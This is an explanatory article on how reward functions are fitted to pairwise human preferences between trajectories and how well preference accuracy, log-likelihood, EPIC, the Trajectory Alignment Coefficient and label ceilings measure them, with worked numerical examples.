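# How Accurately Learned Reward Functions Predict Human Preferences Between Trajectories

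## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a computer agent by trial and error. A reward function gives the agent a number at each step, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects a high total. In a video game the number can come from the score. For many tasks, though, nobody knows how to write the function down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. People can still recognise a well-cleaned table, so researchers show them pairs of recorded behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. The agent then trains on the fitted function.

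Researchers usually test a learned reward function by leaving some of the pairs a person has compared out of the fitting, then counting how often the function ranks the two behaviours as the person did. The share of matches is the function's preference accuracy. How informative this accuracy is depends a good deal on where the function came from.

### States, actions, trajectories and returns

The standard terms appear in OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in that state. A policy is the rule (now usually a neural network) that picks the action in each state, so training an agent means adjusting its policy. A trajectory is the record of a run, listing each state followed by the action taken in it. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.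 Christiano and colleagues showed segments of one to two seconds as video clips.

A reward is the number for a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment $\tau$:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$$

Take a car crossing a city. The state is the stretch of road the car is on, the action is the turn it takes at the next junction, and the trajectory is the whole trip. If the reward for each stretch is minus the minutes spent on it, the return is minus the length of the trip in minutes. Returns are often negative like this, and the one closer to zero is the better one. (Some authors also discount, meaning that they shrink each reward a little more the later it comes. Christiano and colleagues left this out when they fitted rewards to clips, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when in a two-second clip the good thing happens.)

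The true reward is the function that produced the answers, if one exists, and the learned reward is the function fitted to them.

### Why people compare and do not score

If people scored behaviours as reliably as they compare them, it would be better to ask for scores, because comparisons discard information. Two scores give the order of two behaviours and the size of the gap between them, so they can be turned into a comparison but not recovered from one. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) connects this to the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot make it a better basis for estimation.

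*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes seven experiments on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers randomly assigned to give scores or make comparisons. A single score was often much noisier than a single comparison, and in every experiment the scorers took longer, between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long. According to *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), someone who gives scores has to hold a scale in working memory, and the scale drifts. For example, a clip that earns a 7 in the morning might earn a 5 after a run of excellent ones.

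Christiano and colleagues also chose comparisons because they found consistent comparisons much easier to get from people than consistent scores. They then tested both kinds of data without human raters, fitting one reward function to each segment's exact total reward, supplied by a program, and another to comparisons. Comparisons still worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the totals vary so much in scale that they are hard to fit. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better. Comparisons are therefore easier for people to give consistently and, on some tasks, also seem easier to fit.

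*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), by contrast, argues that two-way choices can be limiting, and that ratings in a few classes capture absolute quality as well as order and may need less human time overall. This is compatible with the crowd-work timings. One comparison can be quicker than one score even if a learner needs many more comparisons, and a rating in a few coarse classes is easier to give than a calibrated score.

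### Human and scripted labellers

A labeller judges which of two behaviours is better. In the 2017 experiments, the human labellers were mostly contractors. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

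A scripted labeller is a program that uses the true reward to calculate each clip's return and picks the clip with the higher one. It answers instantly and costs almost nothing, and researchers can compare the learned reward directly with the true one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) use scripted labellers in their benchmark, *B-Pref*, because testing many algorithms with real people takes too long. They consider a perfect labeller unrealistic, so they also built flawed ones: one chooses partly at random, depending on the gap between the returns, one gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, and one gives more weight to the end of the clip. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, or declare ties.

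Scripted and human labellers can differ. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a maze task in which the human labeller noticed which way the robot was heading and answered correctly, while the script did not account for it. The same paper warns that tests on scripted labels can mislead. Such tests show whether a method can recover a function that somebody wrote down, but not whether it can recover what a person wants, so the meaning of a reported accuracy depends on which kind of labeller was used.

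### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

People who see two nearly equal clips will sometimes pick the worse one. To fit a reward to their choices, a researcher needs a rule that turns two returns into a probability of choosing one over the other. Nearly everyone uses the rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

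Here $A \succ B$ means that the labeller prefers $A$ to $B$. The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in returns. If the returns are equal, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers $A$ is 50%. It rises to 73% if $A$'s return is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. As Christiano and colleagues note, Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

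Lee and colleagues vary the model by multiplying the returns by a constant. When the constant is zero, the modelled labeller chooses at random, and as it grows, the labeller becomes more certain to choose the trajectory with the higher return. Christiano and colleagues add the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious. All these variants assume that people judge by return, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that regret predicts their choices better.

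Fitting means choosing the learned reward that makes the actual answers as probable as possible. In practice a computer minimises the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \log \hat P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log\big(1 - \hat P(A \succ B)\big) \right]$$

$\hat P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability under the learned reward. The label $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose $A$, 0 if the labeller chose $B$, and 0.5 for a tie.

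In an invented example, the learned reward halfway through training gives segment $A$ a return of 1.0 and segment $B$ 1.5, but the labeller chose $A$.

1. The difference $G(A) - G(B)$ is −0.5, so the model puts the probability of the labeller's actual choice at $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.38.
2. The loss for this pair is $-\log 0.38$, about 0.97. A coin flip would have cost 0.69, so the learned reward is doing worse than guessing here.
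3. The slope of the loss tells the computer which way to move. For a chosen segment the push upwards equals one minus the predicted probability, here 0.62, and the rejected segment gets an equal push downwards.
4. If the computer moves each return by exactly that much, $A$ rises to 1.62 and $B$ falls to 0.88. The predicted probability is now 0.68 and the loss 0.39.

The next push on this pair would be smaller (0.32), because the prediction is already closer to the answer. Later pushes would keep shrinking but never reach zero, because with a single comparison the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is the best fit. Other labels limit the gap. If four people see the same pair and three choose $A$, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 3$ (about 1.1), where the predicted probability of $A$ is 75%.

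The example simplifies training by adjusting each segment's return directly. In practice, the computer adjusts the parameters of a function that assigns a reward to every step, which also affects the returns of all other segments with similar steps. The learned reward can therefore rank pairs that nobody has labelled, but it can also rank them wrongly.

The method has hardly changed since 2017. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still starts from the same model and loss, and *RENEW* (2026) applies them to a learned simulator of the world instead. When developers fit language models to human preferences, people compare written responses. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) reports that the Bradley-Terry model is the predominant approach there too.

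### What comparisons cannot fix

The formula uses only the differences between returns, so adding 10 to every return changes no prediction. A learned return of 4 is therefore good or bad only in comparison with the returns of other trajectories.

When a reward function scores single steps, adding a constant to every step's reward can change which trajectory it favors if the trajectories differ in length. Adding 0.1 per step raises the total for a 50-step trajectory by 5. If all trajectories have 50 steps, the increases cancel in every comparison, but longer trajectories would gain more. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, describes how this can badly distort a test. In a standard exercise, an agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, so longer episodes are better. A learned reward that gives every step the same positive number is enough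 to solve this task, even though it contains no information about the pole. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for this reason.

Comparisons of clips also reveal little about where in a clip the reward falls. Rewards of 3 and 0 on two successive steps give the same return as rewards of 1 and 2. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons constrain the order of the clips but do not determine a unique per-step reward.

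*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited comparisons can leave the reward function partly undetermined. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare whole trajectories, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The data then don't determine the reward on steps that no run can reach. They also can't rule out potential shaping, which assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. If all starting states have the same $\Phi$, every return shifts by the same amount and every comparison stays the same. Comparing fragments of all lengths, down to single steps, would rule out potential shaping,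 but hardly anyone collects such data.

A labeller who never errs gives the same answers whether the true reward is $r$ or $2r$, so those answers can't determine the reward's scale. If the labeller errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the scale can be inferred from how often they choose each trajectory. Choosing $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time means $A$'s reward is higher by 1, and 88% means it is higher by 2. Noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than noiseless ones, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Inferring the scale this way requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form and each pair to be compared many times, so it is probably of little practical help. Christiano and colleagues treated the scale as arbitrary and rescaled the learned reward to a fixed spread.

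### Linear rewards and several objectives

The function to fit can be a large neural network, as in 2017, or something much simpler. The simplest common choice is a linear reward:

$$r(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots$$

The features $\phi$ are measurable properties of a step, such as minutes and litres of fuel, and the weights $w$ set how much each one counts. In *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, the features are given in advance and only the weights are learned. One can then predict a choice by subtracting the features of one trajectory from those of the other, multiplying the difference by the weights, and checking the sign of the result (*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, 2024). However, a linear reward can express only what its features allow. Bewley and colleagues call linear models very limited and neural networks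 hard to inspect, and propose decision trees as a compromise.

Weights have a second role when a task has several objectives. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each objective its own reward function and combines these functions using a set of weights, called a weight setting. In the paper's running example, a driver has two routes to the same destination. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested centre, and route 2 is a slightly slower motorway trip that burns much less fuel. The driver cares twice as much about efficiency (time) as about sustainability (fuel), so the weight setting is (2, 1).

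| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 |
| Route 2 | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4 |

Route 2 has the higher total reward, although route 1 is better on efficiency, which the driver cares about more. (One sentence in the paper describes route 2 as better on efficiency too, but this is an error, since route 1's −1.8 is higher than route 2's −2.1.) The totals are so close that a labeller who followed the Bradley-Terry model would choose route 2 only 55% of the time.

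Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues caution that the meaning of "twice as much" also depends on the units. If we measure time in units half as long, the efficiency scores become −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, route 1 now scores −9.2 and route 2 scores −9.6, so route 1 wins.

With several objectives, it matters how much better one trajectory is than another on each objective. If route 1 is quicker and route 2 greener, deciding which has the better total requires knowing how much quicker and how much greener. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn the reward for each objective from pairs labelled with a fraction between 0 and 1, rather than from plain choices. Each fraction equals the Bradley-Terry probability under the true reward. They prove that a perfect fit to these labels gives every compared trajectory its true return plus a constant, which is the same for all trajectories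 connected by a chain of comparisons. This constant doesn't affect which route has the better total, because it shifts both totals equally. Since people cannot supply exact fractions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take them from a known reward in their experiments and suggest approximating them from ratings in real use.

### Training, validation and held-out pairs

A flexible enough function can fit its training labels almost perfectly, mistakes included, and still rank new pairs badly. Researchers therefore split their labelled pairs. They use training pairs to adjust the parameters, as in the worked example above, and validation pairs to make choices such as when to stop training or how strongly to penalise extreme parameters. A fair final test needs a third set that influenced neither the parameters nor those choices. Any labelled pair not used to adjust the parameters is called held-out,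 including validation pairs, but a score on validation pairs tends to overstate accuracy on new pairs because they guided the tuning.

Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of the reward function, each on a random sample of the comparisons, and held out a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the data as a validation set for each copy. They used the held-out comparisons to tune the penalty on large parameters, adjusting it so that the loss on validation pairs stayed 10% to 50% higher than the loss on training pairs.

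"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" judged success mainly by the trained agent's behaviour. On eight simulated robot tasks, the existing reward function was hidden from the agent and used afterwards to grade its behaviour. With 700 comparisons, agents came close to the performance of those trained on the real reward. A backflip task had no reward function to grade with, so the evidence of success was a video. It showed a simulated one-legged robot, trained with about 900 comparisons, repeatedly flipping and landing upright. Those comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time.

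## What preference accuracy counts and what it ignores

Christiano and colleagues had to train an agent before they could judge a learned reward by the agent's behaviour. Preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the learned reward ranks as the labeller did, needs no agent. With $N$ pairs, $C_i$ for the chosen trajectory in pair $i$, $R_i$ for the rejected one, and $\hat G$ for the return under the learned reward:

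$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat G(C_i) - \hat G(R_i) > 0\big]$$

The term after the sum is 1 if the difference is positive and 0 otherwise. Guessing by coin flip scores 50% on average.

Preference accuracy depends only on the sign of the difference between two trajectories' returns. A margin of 0.001 counts as much as a margin of 100, and any change to the reward that keeps the returns in the same order leaves the accuracy unchanged. Some of this insensitivity is useful, because a change such as doubling the reward doesn't affect which behaviour is best and so shouldn't affect the accuracy. Potential shaping also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and it cancels out when comparing whole trajectories that start in the same state.

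Ignoring the size of differences in return is harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A person would rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the reward function ranks all three pairs correctly. But if a drive ends in a crash one time in ten, its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, even though most people would rather stay parked. A crash penalty of −100 would fix this by lowering the expected return to −1. Accuracy on single trajectories would be the same with either penalty, because the three original rankings don't change. Researchers would have to ask labellers about gambles as well to detect the difference.

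### Equal accuracy, different log-likelihood

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the learned reward assigns to the labeller's answers. It equals the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, so higher (closer to zero) is better. Suppose we test two learned rewards on the same five held-out pairs. For each pair, the table lists the return of the chosen trajectory minus that of the rejected one.

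| | Pairs 1 to 4, each | Pair 5 | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward P | +2 | −0.2 | 80% | −1.31 |
| Reward Q | +0.2 | −5 | 80% | −7.40 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 50% | −3.47 |

P is confident when it ranks a pair correctly and gives probabilities near 50% when it is wrong. Q does the opposite. Although Q ranks four pairs in five correctly, its log-likelihood is worse than if it had assigned 50% to every pair. Pair 5 alone accounts for 5.0 of Q's total negative log-likelihood of 7.4.

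Log-likelihood has its own weakness because it depends on the reward's scale. Multiplying P by ten leaves its choices unchanged but lowers its log-likelihood to −2.13, because the small mistake on pair 5 becomes a confident one. It is fairer to find each reward's best scale on validation pairs before comparing the rewards. If the five test pairs are used for this instead, which is not a fair test, P's log-likelihood rises to −0.98, while Q does no better than a coin flip at any positive scale.

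Whether P is really better than Q depends on whether the label on pair 5 is right. If the label is wrong, Q was right to disagree with it strongly, and accuracy, which counts every error equally, penalizes Q less than a score that grows with the size of the error. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows what a wrong label does in training, using a toy problem with one weight to learn and five comparisons, one of them deliberately mislabelled. Under cross-entropy, the wrong label kept pulling on the weight with a force of about 1.5, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for each correct label, and the weight barely grew. The paper's alternative loss, Soft-TAC, passes each difference in returns through a curve that flattens out at both ends, which makes it a smooth approximation to counting correct rankings. With that loss, the wrong label's pull shrank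 to about 0.0006. However, Soft-TAC also nearly removes the pull of correct labels that are hard to fit.

### Ties

The formula for accuracy does not account for ties. Labellers report a tie when two trajectories look equally good to them. A learned reward can also produce a tie by giving two trajectories exactly the same return. This happens often with a reward that only counts collisions, but almost never with a neural network that outputs decimals.

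People who test automatic scores for machine translation have the same problem and have debated it for longer. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives a six-item example that also applies to trajectories. Suppose a labeller considers four trajectories equally poor, a fifth better and a sixth best. Six of the 15 pairs are then tied. Reward 1 gives the six trajectories returns of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it matches every tie but swaps the top two. Reward 2 gives returns of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it orders every untied pair correctly but also ranks the four trajectories that the labeller considers equal.

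| Rule for ties | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair the labeller tied | 8/9 = 89% | 9/9 = 100% |
| Half credit for every pair the labeller tied | 11/15 = 73% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Full credit for a matching tie, half if only one side ties | 14/15 = 93% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Full credit for a matching tie, none if only one side ties | 14/15 = 93% | 9/15 = 60% |
| As in the row above, but returns less than 1.5 apart count as tied | 10/15 = 67% | 10/15 = 67% |

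The returns and labels are the same in every row, yet Reward 2's score ranges from 60% to 100%, and either reward can score higher. Deutsch and colleagues favour full credit for a matching tie and none otherwise. For learned rewards, how to score ties should probably depend on what the reward is for. If an agent only has to avoid the worse of two options, giving equally good trajectories different returns does no harm, and dropping ties is reasonable. If the reward will be added to others, a gap of 3 between two equally good trajectories can outweigh a real difference on another objective, so the score ought to count that gap as an error.

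Dropping ties is safest when only the labeller's ties determine which pairs are removed. If ties in the reward also remove pairs, two rewards are scored on different sets of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues found this problem in the results of a 2022 competition between translation metrics. MaTESe, a metric that produces many ties, scored 0.281 on a rank correlation, ahead of Metric-X at 0.270. The calculation left out any group of translations in which all the scores were equal, so MaTESe's result came from 773 groups and Metric-X's from 1,133. On the same 773 groups, Metric-X scored 0.296, which put it ahead of MaTESe.

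Counting every tie in the metric's scores as an error has a different flaw, because breaking the ties at random then gets about half of them right. On one older version of the correlation, random tie-breaking would have raised MaTESe's result from −0.46 to about 0.15 without adding any information.

Giving credit for ties also moves the baseline away from 50%. In the competition's English–German data, human raters tied 53% of the pairs, so a metric that gives every translation the same score gets 53% of the pairs right. The best metric reached 60.5%, which is a better result than it seems next to the accuracies people usually report.

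A tolerance, as in the last row of the table, counts nearly equal rewards as ties, so a reward function that never produces exact ties can still get credit for predicting them. (The Roadworld and Firefighters tests, covered in a later section, use a tolerance of 0.04.) A fixed tolerance is risky because the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary. Here, with a tolerance of 1.5, Reward 2 gets one more pair right and Reward 1 gets four fewer. Deutsch and colleagues instead search for the tolerance that gives each metric its highest accuracy, which would leave Reward 1 at 93% with no tolerance and put Reward 2 at 67%. They run this search on the test data and argue that the comparison remains fair because every metric gets the same advantage. That seems right for ranking metrics, but the resulting accuracy is no longer a strictly held-out score.

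The best tolerance may not carry over to new data either. For English–German, it changed little from the 2021 data to the 2022 data. For Chinese–English, the best tolerance for 2021 was close to zero and worked badly on the 2022 pairs, probably because raters tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Ties based on a tolerance also aren't transitive. With a tolerance of 1.5, a return of 1 ties with 2, and 2 ties with 3, but 1 doesn't tie with 3.

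### Equally good, or impossible to compare

A labeller who declines to choose between two trajectories may not consider them equally good. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, July 2026) allows four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good (indifference), or none of these holds (incomparability).

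A labeller who judges car journeys on speed and safety is indifferent between two journeys that match on both. If one journey is much faster and the other much safer, a labeller with no fixed exchange rate between speed and safety may be unable to rank them. A small improvement distinguishes the two cases. Making one of the matching journeys a minute faster makes it the better one, but making the fast, risky journey a minute faster probably still leaves the labeller unable to rank the pair.

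No single reward function can express this, since any two returns are either equal or in some order. Drago and colleagues therefore give each objective its own return. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between two trajectories, one for each of $d$ objectives. Their model extends Bradley-Terry by giving each of the four answers a weight:

- first better: $e^{\text{sum}(\delta)/2}$
- second better: $e^{-\text{sum}(\delta)/2}$
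- equally good: $e^{\alpha}$
- incomparable: $e^{\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\text{std}(\delta)+\beta}$

The probability of an answer is its weight divided by the total of all four. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the labeller gives the two undecided answers, and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the labeller is to conflict. The standard deviation, $\text{std}(\delta)$, is large when the objectives disagree. With the constants that the paper uses in its experiment ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 0.5$), the probabilities for two invented pairs are:

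| Difference in speed and safety | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| +5 and −5 | 3% | 3% | 7% | 88% |

The differences add up to zero in both rows, so a reward function that only tracks the total would treat the pairs as identical.

With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to an extension of Bradley-Terry that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie falls smoothly as the gap in returns grows. If $\alpha = 0$, it is 33% when the returns are equal and 18% when they differ by 3. A researcher who uses this model can score ties by log-likelihood without setting a tolerance.

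Researchers usually discard incomparable pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did with "can't tell" answers. How much information this loses depends on why the labeller couldn't tell. If the clip was too short or the question unclear, the answer held little information about the task. If the objectives conflicted, discarding the answer loses information about the separate objectives. In the model of Drago and colleagues, once the incomparable answers are gone, the relative chances of the other three answers depend only on the sum of the differences, so the remaining pairs can reveal only the total reward.

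Drago and colleagues prove that if the data include incomparable answers and sufficiently varied pairs, they determine two objectives except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. For three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of reward functions fit equally well. Drago and colleagues illustrate this on a 5 × 5 grid with 5,000 comparisons. With two objectives, the method recovered "reach the target" almost exactly and got the shape of "reach the top row" right. With three, part of the penalty for going near obstacles appeared in the other two. The labeller was a program that answered according to the model itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether people use the four buttons in this way.

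Discarding pairs also makes the learned reward look more accurate. Suppose a labeller sees 100 pairs, answers "can't tell" on 20, and the learned reward matches 72 of the other 80. The reported accuracy is 90%. The learned reward still ranks the 20 discarded pairs, and an agent trained on it will act on that ranking, but the 90% doesn't measure whether the ranking is acceptable. If the labeller answered "can't tell" because objectives conflicted, these are also the pairs where the balance between objectives matters most. A paper should at least report how many pairs it discarded. Forcing labellers to choose isn't clearly better, since Drago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to pick.

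### Scores that use more than the order

Several other scores use information that accuracy leaves out, and most of them need something that accuracy doesn't.

| Score | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | Share of pairs in the labeller's order | Labelled pairs |
| Held-out log-likelihood | Probability assigned to the labeller's answers | Labelled pairs and a model of how labellers choose |
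| Cosine alignment | Angle between learned and true weights | A linear reward and the true weights |
| Relative reward | True return of the plan that looks best under the learned reward, as a share of the best possible | The true reward and a planner |
| EPIC distance | Disagreement between two reward functions on single steps | A second reward function and a choice of steps to compare |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Agreement in order, adjusted for ties | Labelled pairs |

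Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) use three of these measures in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* and discuss their limits. They like log-likelihood because it works with real people, whose true weights nobody knows. Their method learns a range of plausible weights, so they average the probability over that range before taking the logarithm. But a log-likelihood of −7.4 means little by itself, and the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same data. It also depends heavily on how much noise the model includes in people's answers. With a lot of noise, no answer gets a very low probability, so bad predictions lower the score only slightly.

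Cosine alignment applies when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It compares the learned weights $\hat w$ with the true weights $w^*$:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\hat w \cdot w^*}{\lVert \hat w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert}$$

Alignment is 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on which test pairs are chosen. But an alignment below 1 doesn't show how good the resulting behaviour is. In the previous section's example, the driver's true weights for efficiency and sustainability are (2, 1), which give route 2 a score of −5.4 and route 1 a score of −5.6. Learned weights of (3, 1) have an alignment of 0.99 but rank route 1 higher. Learned weights of (1, 1) have a lower alignment, 0.95, but rank route 2 higher, as the driver does.

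Relative reward directly measures how errors in the learned weights affect behavior. A planner finds the best trajectory under the learned weights and the best one under the true weights, and the score is the first trajectory's true return divided by the second's. In one of Wilde and colleagues' driving simulations, the average relative reward after 20 questions was 1, the maximum, while the average alignment was only 0.76. The driving was therefore as good as possible even though the learned weights were far from the true ones. However, the score applies only to the situations in which the planner was run, and weights that work on one road may fail on another. The ratio also assumes that returns are positive. For the two routes, it gives the wrong choice −5.6/−5.4, or 1.04, which is above the maximum even though that route is worse. With negative returns, the plain difference (0.2 here),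 called regret, is the safer measure.

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, compares two reward functions without labels, a planner or a trained agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define it in two stages. They first remove any potential shaping by replacing each reward $R(s,a,s')$, for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, with

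$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states, $A$ is a random action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If shaping has added something to the reward for entering or leaving a state, the terms in brackets subtract it again. Two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. The second stage takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

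$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation of 1 gives an EPIC distance of 0, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22, and a correlation of −1 gives the maximum of 1. Pearson correlation doesn't depend on scale, but it does depend on relative size, so two rewards that differ only in having crash penalties of −50 and −100 would have a distance above 0 if the steps included crashes. The distance also puts an upper limit on the regret of an agent that perfectly optimises the wrong reward, provided the coverage distribution includes the steps that agent would take.

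EPIC needs a second reward function to compare the learned one against. In a benchmark this can be the true reward, but with human labellers there usually isn't one, so Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large set of human data. Since EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, the learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. But somebody still has to establish that last distance, and the obvious way to try is to test the stand-in on held-out preferences, which means relying on preference accuracy again.

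### Rank correlation and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that dates from 1938, is preference accuracy on a different scale. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, $Q = N - P$, and

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{N} = \frac{2P}{N} - 1 = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

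An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a tau of 0, and 75% to a tau of 0.5. A tau of 0.67 means that 83% of the pairs are in the right order, though it is easy to misread as 67% accuracy.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper, is a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

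$X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as tied, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the labeller ranks as tied. The driving example has four options (the safe trip, the parked car, the crash and the gamble), which make six pairs. The reward orders five of them correctly and one incorrectly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient reveals the weak crash penalty because the test includes the gamble. Accuracy on the same six pairs would reveal it too.

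When there are ties, the coefficient is no longer a rescaled accuracy. It gives no credit for pairs tied in both rankings, and Deutsch and colleagues object to this form of Kendall's tau for that reason. In their six-item example, the coefficient is nearly the same for Reward 1 (0.78) and Reward 2 (0.77), while their own accuracy measure gives 93% and 60%.

Muslimani and colleagues then tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward function. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning worked on a small grid task called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent has to find food and water. They saw 12 trajectories in an expert's order of preference and chose between two reward functions at a time. Everyone worked under three conditions:

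| What participants saw | Picked the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The differences from the first condition are statistically significant. Participants were faster on average with the coefficient, but that difference was not significant, and the timing excludes the work of ranking the trajectories. The "expert" was the task's own performance measure, so the coefficient used error-free preferences. A real expert would make mistakes, which might reduce the coefficient's advantage.

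The follow-up from January 2026 was harder and more realistic. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match the preferences of an expert (one of the paper's authors) who had labelled 148 pairs of clips. Six participants saw the coefficient for each set of weights they tried, and five didn't. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of episodes for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that didn't. The groups' workload ratings were 2.81 and 4.07, respectively. Both differences are significant, but the groups are tiny. In the group that didn't see the coefficient, one participant's agents landed on the pad 99% of the time, and the other four participants' agents never did.

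These results support using the coefficient to help people write rewards by hand, though it is so close to accuracy that showing them the accuracy would probably have helped about as much. The results are weaker evidence that a higher coefficient means a better reward. In the Lunar Lander study, a reward with a coefficient of 0.62 trained agents that landed on the pad every time, while one with 0.68 trained agents that never did. Whether any of these scores predicts an agent's behaviour is a separate question, covered in a later section.

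## How inconsistent labels limit the score

Preference accuracy measures how often a learned reward function agrees with people's answers, which are inconsistent. If a person would pick the left clip seven times out of ten, no reward function can match that person's next answer more than 70% of the time on average. The label ceiling is the highest expected accuracy that any predictor can reach on a given set of pairs. A score of 75% is excellent if the ceiling is 76%, but mediocre if it is 100%.

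### Deriving the ceiling

For each held-out pair, let $p$ be the probability that a new label gives the more common answer, so that $p$ lies between 50% and 100%. A predictor that gives the more common answer is right with probability $p$, and one that gives the other answer is right with probability $1-p$. The best strategy is to give the more common answer every time, so over $N$ pairs

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

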